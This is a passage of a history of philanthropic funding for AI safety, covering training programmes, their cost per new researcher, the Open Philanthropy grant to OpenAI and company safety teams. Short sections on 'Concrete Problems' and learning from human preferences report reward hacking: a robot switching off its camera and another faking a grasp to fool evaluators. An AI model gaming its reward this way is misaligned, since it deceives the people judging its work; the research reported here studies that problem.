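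Events inside the Biden administration support the critics, at least up to 2022. Chivvis (2026) studied Biden's China strategy and found that AI safety "only entered the discussion late". The one agreement he described came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, would control decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In 2020, Muehlhauser had used almost the same danger as an example of how even limited AI systems could cause a catastrophe.

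The better argument for CSET is that when politicians finally wanted to know about the larger risks of AI, at least one person who had worked at the donor-funded think tank before then was already in the White House. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan* records that Buchanan stayed in the White House for all four years and served as its special adviser on AI.

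## Fellowships and workshops that trained new researchers

CSET could hire people with careers in intelligence or defence, but technical AI safety had no similar pool of experienced people. In 2016 few computer science students had a supervisor who worked on AI risk, so donors paid for workshops, courses and fellowships that might turn interested outsiders into researchers. Most of these programmes cost little compared with the research groups. Many of their alumni went on to work in the field, though it is hard to say how many would have done so anyway.

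### First contact

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and MIRI began their AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops in February 2018. About 15 people at a time spent four or five days discussing how to reason well, when powerful AI might arrive and which technical problems it would pose. According to CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019), the workshops took up about a third of its staff's time.

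By August 2019 eight alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and CFAR's *August Newsletter* reports that roughly half of them thought the workshops had played a substantial part. At the end of the year CFAR counted 12 alumni with jobs or internships in technical safety research and believed that the workshops had made some real difference to nine of them. With six to nine workshops a year, perhaps 175 to 250 people had attended by then. By CFAR's judgement, about one participant in 20 or 25 took a safety job or internship partly because of a workshop.

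MIRI also used the workshops to look for staff. This put some participants in an awkward position, because newcomers who are still deciding whether they believe AI is dangerous may not want to voice doubts in front of a possible employer. *AIRCS Workshop* is a participant's account of failing to get a job at MIRI. Half a week after attending, the participant heard that MIRI would not go ahead with their application. A MIRI staff member replied that inviting them had been a gamble, because they were clever but knew little about AI safety.

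AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, put people into small teams under a research lead. Each team spent some weeks on a project and wrote up the result. Later camps ran online and part-time. One alumnus remembered the first camp accepting about 80 per cent of applicants, because almost everyone who applied at the time was already serious.

The AGI Safety Fundamentals course, the largest introduction to AI safety in this period, came at the period's end. In November 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and the organisers of EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, discussed a reading group that was Cambridge's only regular activity on AI safety. Newcomers could not follow it and soon left, and the experts learned little. Ngo instead wrote a seven-week curriculum, which became the course. Ten leaders of local groups tried it early in 2021 so that they could teach it later.

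EA Cambridge expected about 50 applications for the summer round and received about 260. It accepted 168 people, and about 120 of them attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Of the 28 discussion leaders, eleven had the machine learning knowledge of a computer science undergraduate, and only four had a doctorate in machine learning or worked in it professionally. For the next round, the organisers offered each leader £800. At that rate, the leaders of the 2021 course would have cost about £133 per participant, excluding the organisers' time.

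### Trying out the work

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, started in 2015, was the earliest attempt to find out whether people were good at research and enjoyed it, which a reading course cannot show. In June 2016, 14 people, from undergraduates to assistant professors, attended for 16 days. They spent four days on CFAR's reasoning exercises, two learning about MIRI's research and three working on open problems, with forecasting practice and conversations with MIRI's staff at the end. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the 2015 round had produced one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers. The fifth and last round mentioned in MIRI's announcements took place in August 2019.

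MIRI also ran summer internships in 2018. Its retraining grant from Open Philanthropy that year paid for stipends so that programmers could afford to leave their jobs, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*.

Other groups let people try research for longer. CHAI took interns, and FHI's Research Scholars Programme paid people early in their careers to explore subjects before settling on one. The organisers of AI Safety Camp listed four camp alumni who became FHI scholars and two who became CHAI interns. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000, through BERI, for stipends at a summer research fellowship run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Longterm Wiki has a copy of the grant record.

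### Paying for a doctorate

The Open Phil AI Fellowship was the most expensive programme. It paid doctoral students in machine learning for up to five years, at $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees (Bergal 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). Fellows could choose their own research and met once or twice a year.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total award | Award per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
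| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | not published | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The totals are Open Philanthropy's estimates because tuition and exchange rates change. For 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) mentions four fellows but includes profiles of five, while Good Ventures recorded five fellows and $1.3 million. Perhaps one of the five gave up the award. Using the smaller 2021 figures, the four classes cost $6.87 million for 29 fellows, or about $237,000 each.

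Five years of stipends alone would come to $200,000 at the 2021 rate, so many of the smaller awards probably went to students partway through a doctorate. The 2022 figure is also low because Open Philanthropy and FLI split the cost of five of that year's fellows.

Open Philanthropy's fellows were already strong when they were selected, and some did not need a fellowship to have a career in AI. The 2018 class included Chris Maddison, a founding member of the AlphaGo project, and Noam Brown, who had created the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez, in the 2019 class, had worked at Google Brain with Geoffrey Hinton.

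Most of the 30 people profiled from 2018 to 2021 did not describe their work as preventing a catastrophe. Five mentioned giving machines human values or working out what people want. Many more wrote about making systems reliable or easier to understand, and a few had subjects with no obvious link to safety, such as making machine learning cheaper. Gomez was working on networks with trillions of parameters, which is closer to building powerful AI than to restraining it.

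The fellows' later careers varied as much as their profiles. Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, Ethan Perez joined Anthropic to work on safety, and Collin Burns joined an OpenAI team that studied how to control systems smarter than people. Maddison became a professor, Gomez co-founded the AI company Cohere, and Brown worked on game-playing and reasoning systems at Meta and then OpenAI. Hendrycks, Perez and Burns are the fellowship's best results, but they are weak evidence of its influence. When they won their awards, Hendrycks and Burns were already interested in aligning AI with human values, and Perez wanted to build systems that could answer questions people cannot.

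### How SERI MATS grew out of the other programmes

By late 2021, someone could take the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and still not know how to get from there to a job. SERI started the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS) to fill this gap. Its organisers interviewed promising participants whom the course's discussion leaders had recommended. The chosen scholars were paid to spend ten hours a week for six weeks reading material set by Evan Hubinger and writing a clearer, expanded version of an existing piece of research. Hubinger, then at MIRI and the program's only mentor, judged the results, and those who passed had two months to work on problems from his list (SERI, December 2021).

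MATS recruited people through a course written for a Cambridge reading group, and a MIRI researcher taught them. Open Philanthropy provided the money and BERI handled it. All of these came out of the earlier years of funding, which is a better argument for that funding than any one programme's results. A student group could hardly have started MATS so fast in 2016, when there was no course to recruit from and almost no one available to teach.

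The programme grew quickly. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first group of scholars and, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, $1,008,127 for the second in 2022. It gave $2,047,268 for the third, more than ten times the first sum.

### The funnel as arithmetic

The number of researchers a programme adds to the field is a product of four numbers:

researchers gained = entrants × share finishing × share hired × share staying

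If 100 people started a course, 70 finished, employers hired one in five of those, and three-quarters of those hired stayed for several years, the course would produce 10 or 11 lasting hires. Doubling the number of entrants would double that result only if the number of jobs also doubled. About 120 people finished AGI Safety Fundamentals in the summer of 2021, when estimates of the size of the whole technical AI safety field ranged from under 100 people to about 137. EA Cambridge planned to warn later participants that jobs were limited and that safety research was unlikely to suit all of them.

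AI Safety Camp has the best data, because its organisers paid $10,000 for an outside assessment. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) covers the careers of 101 people who attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp. Yagudin was an alumnus of the camp, but Holton did the investigation independently.

| Participants in camps 4 to 6 | People | Share of the row above |
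|---|---|---|
| attended | 101 | |
| had written something about AI or AI safety, including blog posts | 67 | 66% |
| had a publication in AI or AI safety | 48 | 72% |
| first published after the camp, apart from work begun there | 21 | 44% |
| had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 | 38% |

These rows do not match the four terms exactly. The assessors did not record who finished or who got a job, so publishing is used as a proxy for both, and nobody knows how many of the 21 will stay in the field. Unlike the formula, the last row excludes the 13 of the 21 who would have become researchers anyway. After that adjustment, the camps turned about 8 per cent of participants into new researchers, or about 6 per cent if a quarter of those later leave.

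Holton and Yagudin put the cost per new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, with a wider range of $6,000 to $60,000. They assumed that future camps would take about 100 people a year, cost between $60,000 and $300,000, and turn 5 to 10 per cent of participants into researchers. But the 101 people they traced came from three camps, which averaged only about 34 people each. At $60,000 a camp, the eight researchers would have cost $22,500 each, and at $300,000 a camp, $112,500 each. Larger camps spread the organisers' pay over more people, but they may convert a smaller share, since the keenest people apply first.

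The low figure also depends on people working without pay. The cheapest version in AI Safety Camp's *Funding Case* costs $58,000, including $56,000 to pay two organisers for four months and nothing for participants.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the AI Fellowship. At $237,000 a fellow, each additional researcher cost about $474,000 if the award brought half of the fellows into AI risk work they would not otherwise have done, or about $1.2 million if it brought in one in five. Bergal's announcement invited students who already had funding to apply, so some of the money must have replaced money from other funders.

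This comparison is unfair to the fellowship, since a camp gives someone a few weeks of experience while a fellowship supports several years of research by a highly trained person. The results of different programmes are also hard to add up, because the same person can attend several. One man left his job, joined AI Safety Camp, took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course at the same time, attended MATS and then received a grant to do independent research. At least three programmes could count this one researcher as a success.

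### What the surveys measured

Most programmes evaluated themselves by surveying participants. Respondents from EA Cambridge's 2021 course put their chance of a career in AI safety at 68 per cent on average, up from 57.5 per cent before the course. These figures may overstate the course's effect. Only 83 of the 168 participants replied, probably the more enthusiastic half. They also gave both figures after the course had ended, when they might have remembered having more doubts beforehand than they really had.

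Taken at face value, a rise of 10.5 points among 83 people amounts to between eight and nine extra careers in the field. Participants already rated their chances above 50 per cent at the start, so they were deciding how to enter the field more than whether to. Forty-two per cent finished the course more worried about the danger itself, 5 per cent less worried and 49 per cent about the same.

Holton and Yagudin's survey of camp alumni gave similar results. Of the 24 who answered, four thought the camp had been pivotal in starting them on safety research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Counting only the first four gives a conversion rate of 17 per cent, which falls to 1.6 per cent (4 in 249) if the camp changed nobody's course among those who didn't answer. The true rate is somewhere in between, and the 8 per cent from the career records is a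 reasonable guess.

Open Philanthropy ran its own, more ambitious survey between September and November 2020. It asked about 200 people, most of them working on or interested in the long-term future, what had led them to that work or interest. AI risk was only one of their subjects. Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, had thought it plausible that a few recruiting efforts would prove more than 100 times as influential as the rest, but the respondents spread the credit much more evenly.

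When respondents named their few largest influences, organisations received roughly 40 per cent of the credit, people they had talked to 30 per cent, books and other writing 15 per cent, and local groups and discussion sites 10 per cent. FHI and 80,000 Hours ranked especially high, as did the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. CFAR was in a second tier. By this measure, grants to FHI helped to recruit people as well as pay for research, because recruits had read its books and met its staff.

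The survey provides little evidence about most of the training programmes. Rose thought that most of the influences it captured dated from 2015 to 2018, before AGI Safety Fundamentals and MATS existed and when AI Safety Camp was new. Open Philanthropy also invited only people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to do valuable work, so the survey missed people who had tried a workshop, disliked it and left. Even among those who stayed, organisations associated with the rationalist community, a movement devoted to better reasoning that overlaps with MIRI and CFAR, tended to get more negative responses than others.

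### Whether they would have come anyway

All these figures are subject to selection bias. Programmes choose able people who are already interested, and they are the most likely to become researchers even without help. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* observed that the camp was full of people who had already been thinking about the problem for one to three years. CFAR (2017) had tried to get round this by surveying its alumni and interviewing those who seemed to be doing the most important work, but people's guesses about what they would have done without a programme are weak evidence, particularly if they are grateful to it.

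A lottery among finalists would measure a fellowship's effect better than a survey of its winners. If Open Philanthropy had drawn lots among 20 finalists for ten fellowships, and eight winners and six losers were working on AI risk five years later, the fellowship would have added two researchers to the field, although a survey of the winners would have counted eight. But a difference like this could easily be due to chance. To reliably detect a rise from 60 to 80 per cent, a study needs about 80 people in each group, and the fellowship had only 29 fellows in four years.

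Larger programmes could measure their effect without assigning places at random, by comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. MATS now has enough applicants to do this. In 2026 about 2,200 people applied for around 120 places, and the best 600 or so went forward to be considered by mentors (MATS, 2026). Comparing applicants just above and just below the 600 mark would not work well, because those just above it rarely get a place. If one in 20 did, and the programme raised a scholar's chance of a safety career by 40 percentage points, the two groups would differ by only two points.

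The mentors' rankings are more promising. Each mentor ranks the applicants and makes offers from the top, so the last person to get an offer and the first on the waiting list should be about equally good. About 100 mentors would give close to 100 such pairs. Some people would appear on more than one list, and others would find a place elsewhere, but even a rough comparison of the pairs would be more informative than MATS's alumni survey. At least 90 per cent of respondents from each of the latest cohorts worked at an AI safety organisation, but MATS warned that satisfied alumni were more likely to reply.

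Ryan Kidd of MATS thought the test was too narrow. In his view, MATS mostly speeds up people who would have entered the field anyway, by giving them an experienced mentor so they don't have to send emails and hope for a reply. A programme that brings someone's first useful work forward by a year adds a year of research, even though the formula counts no additional researchers. That could still be worth funding in a field of 100 people, with a good chance of powerful AI arriving within decades.

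A reader of 80,000 Hours' annual review raised an opposite objection, that jobs at the best-known organisations are competitive, so helping one person into such a job mainly keeps out the runner-up, and the gain is only the difference between the two. This objection has least force when employers cannot find anyone suitable. Kidd thought organisations had trouble growing even when they had money, because they lacked people who could lead research. If he was right, the programmes were most valuable when they produced future mentors, which none of the early counts measured.

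### A narrow way in

The 2020 survey also supports the complaint that people entered the field through a small social network. Respondents gave local groups only 10 to 20 per cent of the total credit, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55 per cent of that share, or about a tenth of the total at most. The 30 per cent that went to conversations with particular people is more worrying, since a student in a city without such people could not have those conversations.

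The survey was also a product of that network. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had probably missed many people doing valuable work because its advisers did not know them. MATS also recruited through recommendations at first. This was quick and cheap, and a discussion leader learns more about someone in seven weeks than an application form can show. But a good candidate who had never heard of the course had no chance of being recruited.

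Other programmes were more open. The AI Fellowship chose from hundreds of applicants, and many of its fellows had no visible connection with effective altruism. AGI Safety Fundamentals drew people from around the world, most of them outside Britain. Of those who answered its survey, 82 per cent were men and 70 per cent were white. The share of men was higher than in effective altruism as a whole but about the same as among American computer science graduates, so the course may have inherited that imbalance rather than caused it. One participant concluded that the field was too insular and needed more discussion with other disciplines.

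Recruiting through a network can also narrow what recruits go on to study. The first MATS scholars had only one mentor, Hubinger, so they wrote about research he had chosen. The organisers wanted them to reason about alignment from first principles rather than run experiments. By 2026 MATS had about 100 mentors and offered places in policy and technical governance as well as experimental research.

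## Safety teams inside AI companies compared with donors

People leaving these programmes could also seek jobs at AI companies. DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain all had safety researchers by the end of 2016, and these teams, rather than grant-funded groups, produced the safety work that most changed ordinary AI products. But company and donor funding overlapped, since OpenAI was a charity until 2019 and received $30 million from Open Philanthropy.

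At the end of 2016, the company teams had only a handful of people between them. By June 2017, both DeepMind and OpenAI were writing publicly about their safety teams. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 15 people at OpenAI and twice as many at Google DeepMind, which had by then absorbed Google Brain.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The first well-known paper from these teams was by three researchers at Google Brain, one at OpenAI and two at universities. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that researchers could do useful work on accidents without imagining a superintelligence. They used the example of an office-cleaning robot to explain five problems that researchers could start testing at once. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical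 and speculative".

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns points when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not a stray phone, and it cannot ask about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
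- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The vase example shows why these problems are hard. If the designers penalise the robot for any change in the room, it will also try to stop people from changing things. They could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but stopping suddenly is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They could also penalise the robot for having influence, using a measure from information theory. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the robot almost no influence, because it can only choose whether to press the button.

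The donors had close ties to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In a blog post of the same name, Karnofsky (2016) described four of the paper's six authors as friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, and recommended the paper as an example of the research he would be most excited to fund. Dario Amodei had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI by the end of August, when the Future of Life Institute (2016) published an interview with him.

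### Teaching by comparison

The most influential result of the period came from OpenAI and DeepMind working together on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down, such as a good backflip by a simulated robot. Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a scoring rule for a backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was clumsy.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues let people judge the robot's attempts instead. The method repeats four steps.

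1. The robot moves, at first at random, and the system sends a person two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. The person picks the clip that looks more like a backflip.
3. A second program, the reward predictor, learns to award points so that the clips people pick tend to score higher.
4. The robot practises to earn as many of these predicted points as it can.

The researchers assumed that people choose the better clip more reliably when the difference is larger. If the predictor gives the two clips totals of r₁ and r₂ points, then

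probability that a person picks the first clip = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Two clips with equal totals each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73 per cent, and a three-point lead to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the points until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Chess ratings turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in a similar way.

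Training a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. On a set of standard tasks for simulated robots, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the usual scoring rule. Video games were harder, and in Qbert a program trained on people's choices never got past the first level.

The method also failed in ways that mattered for safety. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reported that a program trained to play Pong learned to knock the ball back and forth endlessly, instead of trying to win, when people stopped giving feedback too early.

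OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a large language model that could continue any text but often didn't do what its users wanted. People compared pairs of written answers instead of clips, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. Its users face a version of the problem with the robot's hand, because a chatbot that learns from people's approval can learn to write answers that only look right.

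### Debate and looking inside networks

Comparing answers stops working when people cannot tell which one is better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the systems are asked where to go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first system points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the considerations that the two systems present as most important.

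A debate can check work that the judge could never repeat. Suppose a system claims to have counted the primes among about a million consecutive numbers, and gives one total for the whole range and another for the lower half. If the overall total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They divide that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A theorem generalizes this reasoning: a judge who can check only simple steps could in principle settle any question in a very large class, including whether a player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with an easily checked proof.

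The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly. With real systems and people, the method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The OpenAI researchers tested debate only on a toy problem, in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), DeepMind researchers called this promising, but doubted that the claim would hold for statements that are hard to check, or that people could judge fairly between systems more persuasive than themselves.

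Chris Olah worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI on interpretability, the attempt to understand a trained network by examining its parts. In 2020 his group described a part of an image-recognition network that detects cars by combining the outputs of earlier parts that detect wheels, windows and car bodies. OpenAI funded this work although it was slow and had no obvious product.

### The $30 million grant

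OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced in March that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support, and that Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems.

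Open Philanthropy expected more from this partnership than from the money. Its staff thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two leading labs openly trying to build transformative AI, and that these labs would decide whether safety research offered good jobs and was respected. They also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. The two organisations had not always agreed. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed spreading AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret.

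The announcement also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties later became part of a wider complaint about conflicts of interest. They also help explain the grant, because the advisers who had persuaded Karnofsky that AI risk was urgent now worked at the organization he was funding.

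Critics objected to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined and was 60 times its grant to MIRI the year before. Since OpenAI's founders had promised $1 billion, the grant was only 3 per cent of OpenAI's expected funds, and Hoffman concluded that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement more than its money. If the money did matter, Hoffman thought, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that would increase the danger from AI. Commenters replied that OpenAI had famous founders and hardly needed an endorsement, and that a promise of $1 billion was not the same as having the money.

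The commenters were right about the money. OpenAI has since said it received about $130 million in donations, so the grant was nearly a quarter of the total. This strengthens the worry that the money sped up OpenAI's research, regardless of what Karnofsky did on the board.

OpenAI soon needed far more money than donors could give. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company, which initially limited investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. According to EA Crux Project's *Deep Learning Revolution (2012-2020)*, OpenAI said it made the change because it needed capital, and some people feared it would drift from its mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, 33 times what Open Philanthropy had given it over three years.

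The best-informed defence of the grant is an anonymous comment in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, by someone who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky about it. The commenter saw an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. They thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its profit-making company before 2019, or that its first donors would have given more. On this view, the grant delayed the creation of the profit-making company, the change critics disliked most. Another participant replied that frontier research is partly luck, so the $30 million bought extra attempts at a breakthrough, and the small added chance of success was a harm.

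In both accounts, the board seat was the main thing Open Philanthropy got for its money, and the seat's effect is hard to establish. The anonymous commenter summarized it as Karnofsky making space for safety concerns and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. OpenAI produced good safety research in those years, but Amodei and Christiano were already there and would presumably have done it anyway.

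Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year that Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had advised Open Philanthropy before she went to CSET, joined the board the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman returned and Toner left the board. Directors concerned about safety had the legal power that Open Philanthropy had wanted to be close to, but they could not make the dismissal last.

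The charity that accepted Open Philanthropy's grant now holds a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI's business, worth roughly $130 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. The article also reports that the charity recently gave $40.5 million to nonprofits for civic engagement and workforce development. Open Philanthropy has no claim on any of this money because its grant was a gift.

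### Anthropic and its first investors

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic the next year with his sister. According to an article copied by Longterm Wiki, he had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and she its vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other employees went with them. They included Olah and Tom Brown, a co-author of the paper on human preferences. People in the field believed that most of OpenAI's safety team had left.

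Some of Anthropic's first investors also appear in the grant lists. The company announced that Jaan Tallinn had led a first round of $124 million, joined by Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The round was about twice Grilo's trend-line estimate of Open Philanthropy's total awards for AI risk in 2021. However, the money bought shares, so the investors could make a profit, and Anthropic went on to build models that competed with OpenAI's. Whether the investment counts as spending on safety depends on whether a safety-minded competitor makes AI development less dangerous or only speeds it up.

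Anthropic had about 40 staff when it raised its second round, of $580 million, in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and most of the money came from people at FTX. When FTX went bankrupt that November, some charities had to return grants from its Future Fund. Anthropic kept its money because the bankruptcy administrators could sell FTX's shares in the company to other investors.

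### Five ways in which the two differed

Companies eventually had far more money than donors, but spent little of it on safety research. In 2016 they supplied less than a third of the field's spending. By one estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, spent a combined $32 million or so a year on safety teams around 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million. That estimate multiplies staff numbers by salaries and overheads, and probably undercounts the cost of computing. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might still fit on one transatlantic flight.

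Companies also paid individuals much better. According to its tax filing, OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a charity. That was more than MIRI's budget for the year. Sutskever was not a safety researcher then, but anyone who could have become a leading machine learning researcher gave up a lot of income to work on a grant.

Access to models mattered little at first but had become very important by 2021. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that training one of their game-playing programs cost about $25 in computing, compared with about $36 for the human judges at the American minimum wage, so a student could have repeated the experiment. Applying the same method of training with human judgments to GPT-3 required the model and the prompts of people already using it, which only OpenAI had. The change hurt experimental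 groups most, because mathematical work like MIRI's needed neither.

Companies gave their researchers a fair amount of freedom, though the limits were seldom written down. Alignment researchers at Google DeepMind mostly choose their own topics, provided they can persuade Rohin Shah that the work would help. But a company has little reason to pay for agent foundations, surveys of other researchers or advice to governments on regulating it. Company researchers who criticise their employer also depend on its goodwill, whereas grantees had to please a donor who was not usually the subject of their research. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026),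 while the researchers warned that others would now be afraid to raise concerns. They also accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

A company can end a safety team very quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, in May 2024, after both leaders had left, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026), and passed its work to other groups. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune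 (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had focused on long-term risks had left within several months.

OpenAI's next team of this kind was also short-lived. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company created the team in September 2024 and closed it early in 2026, after about 16 months. All seven members moved to other teams, and their leader became "chief futurist".

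Outsiders cannot always tell whether a safety team still exists. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that this was wrong and that the leaders for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks all reported to the head of safety. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but the previous head of safety had left only weeks earlier, when the company merged safety with research, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

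Grantees could also lose their funding suddenly, as the charities that FTX funded did, but multi-year awards and exit grants usually gave them a year or more of notice. However, when a company closed a safety team, its members often kept their salaries, while a nonprofit that lost its donor had no other department to move its staff to.

### Could companies have done it alone, and whom did they hire?

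The argument that companies would have kept the field going without donors rests mainly on DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of its founders, worked on the human-preferences paper, and the company paid for its safety team to grow from a handful of people to about 20 by 2022. Companies also had a commercial reason to fund some of this research, because a language model that ignores instructions is hard to sell.

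OpenAI is weaker evidence, because donors, including Open Philanthropy, were still funding it when its researchers wrote the papers on human preferences and debate. That funding lasted until 2019. Counting papers does not settle the comparison either, because the result depends on which papers are included. The *TAI safety bibliographic database* was made partly to help donors assess organisations. In the discussion of it, a reader objected that it included DeepMind's work on making systems hard to fool but left out similar work done elsewhere.

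Without donors, the field would probably have been smaller and worked almost entirely on making learning systems do what their makers wanted. DeepMind would probably still have had a safety team, and Google Brain might well have published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. No company seems likely to have founded CHAI, trained policy staff in Washington or repeated AI Impacts' survey.

The other claim, that donors supplied the people companies hired, is only partly true of the early years. According to the Center for Effective Altruism, the companies had hired several people from MIRI and FHI by the end of 2016. The human-preferences paper had six authors, three of whom had earlier ties to the same circle. Leike had worked at FHI, Christiano had helped start AI Impacts, and Amodei advised Open Philanthropy. But most of the large grants came after these people had entered the field.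 Amodei had worked at Baidu and Google, and could have chosen among many jobs without any donor's help.

The claim is stronger for people hired later, such as Shah, Hubinger, Perez and Burns, who had all done donor-funded research before they joined companies. The companies did not reimburse the donors, and the groups that had trained these researchers had to replace them.

Some people left companies for donor-funded work. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Researchers who disliked how a company treated safety could leave and continue their work only if someone else paid them, and in 2021 that was usually Open Philanthropy, Tallinn or a company Tallinn had helped to finance. In 2024 Leike resigned from OpenAI and within weeks joined Anthropic, one of the companies Tallinn had helped to finance.

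## What existed when attention returned in 2022–2023

ChatGPT brought AI to public attention at the end of 2022, and within a year governments wanted people who understood its worst dangers. Few of the famous people who warned of catastrophe in 2023 owed their position to the donors, who had done much more for the people who organised the warnings, tested the models and joined the first government team.

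The only lists of who mattered in 2023 are partial. They include the leading signatories of the extinction statement, the researchers the British government named when it built its AI safety team, and the witnesses at Senate hearings. All of them favour prominent people, so they miss grantees whose work was less visible.

### Who signed the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Dan Hendrycks's nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. According to The New York Times' *A.I. Poses "Risk of Extinction," Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed it.

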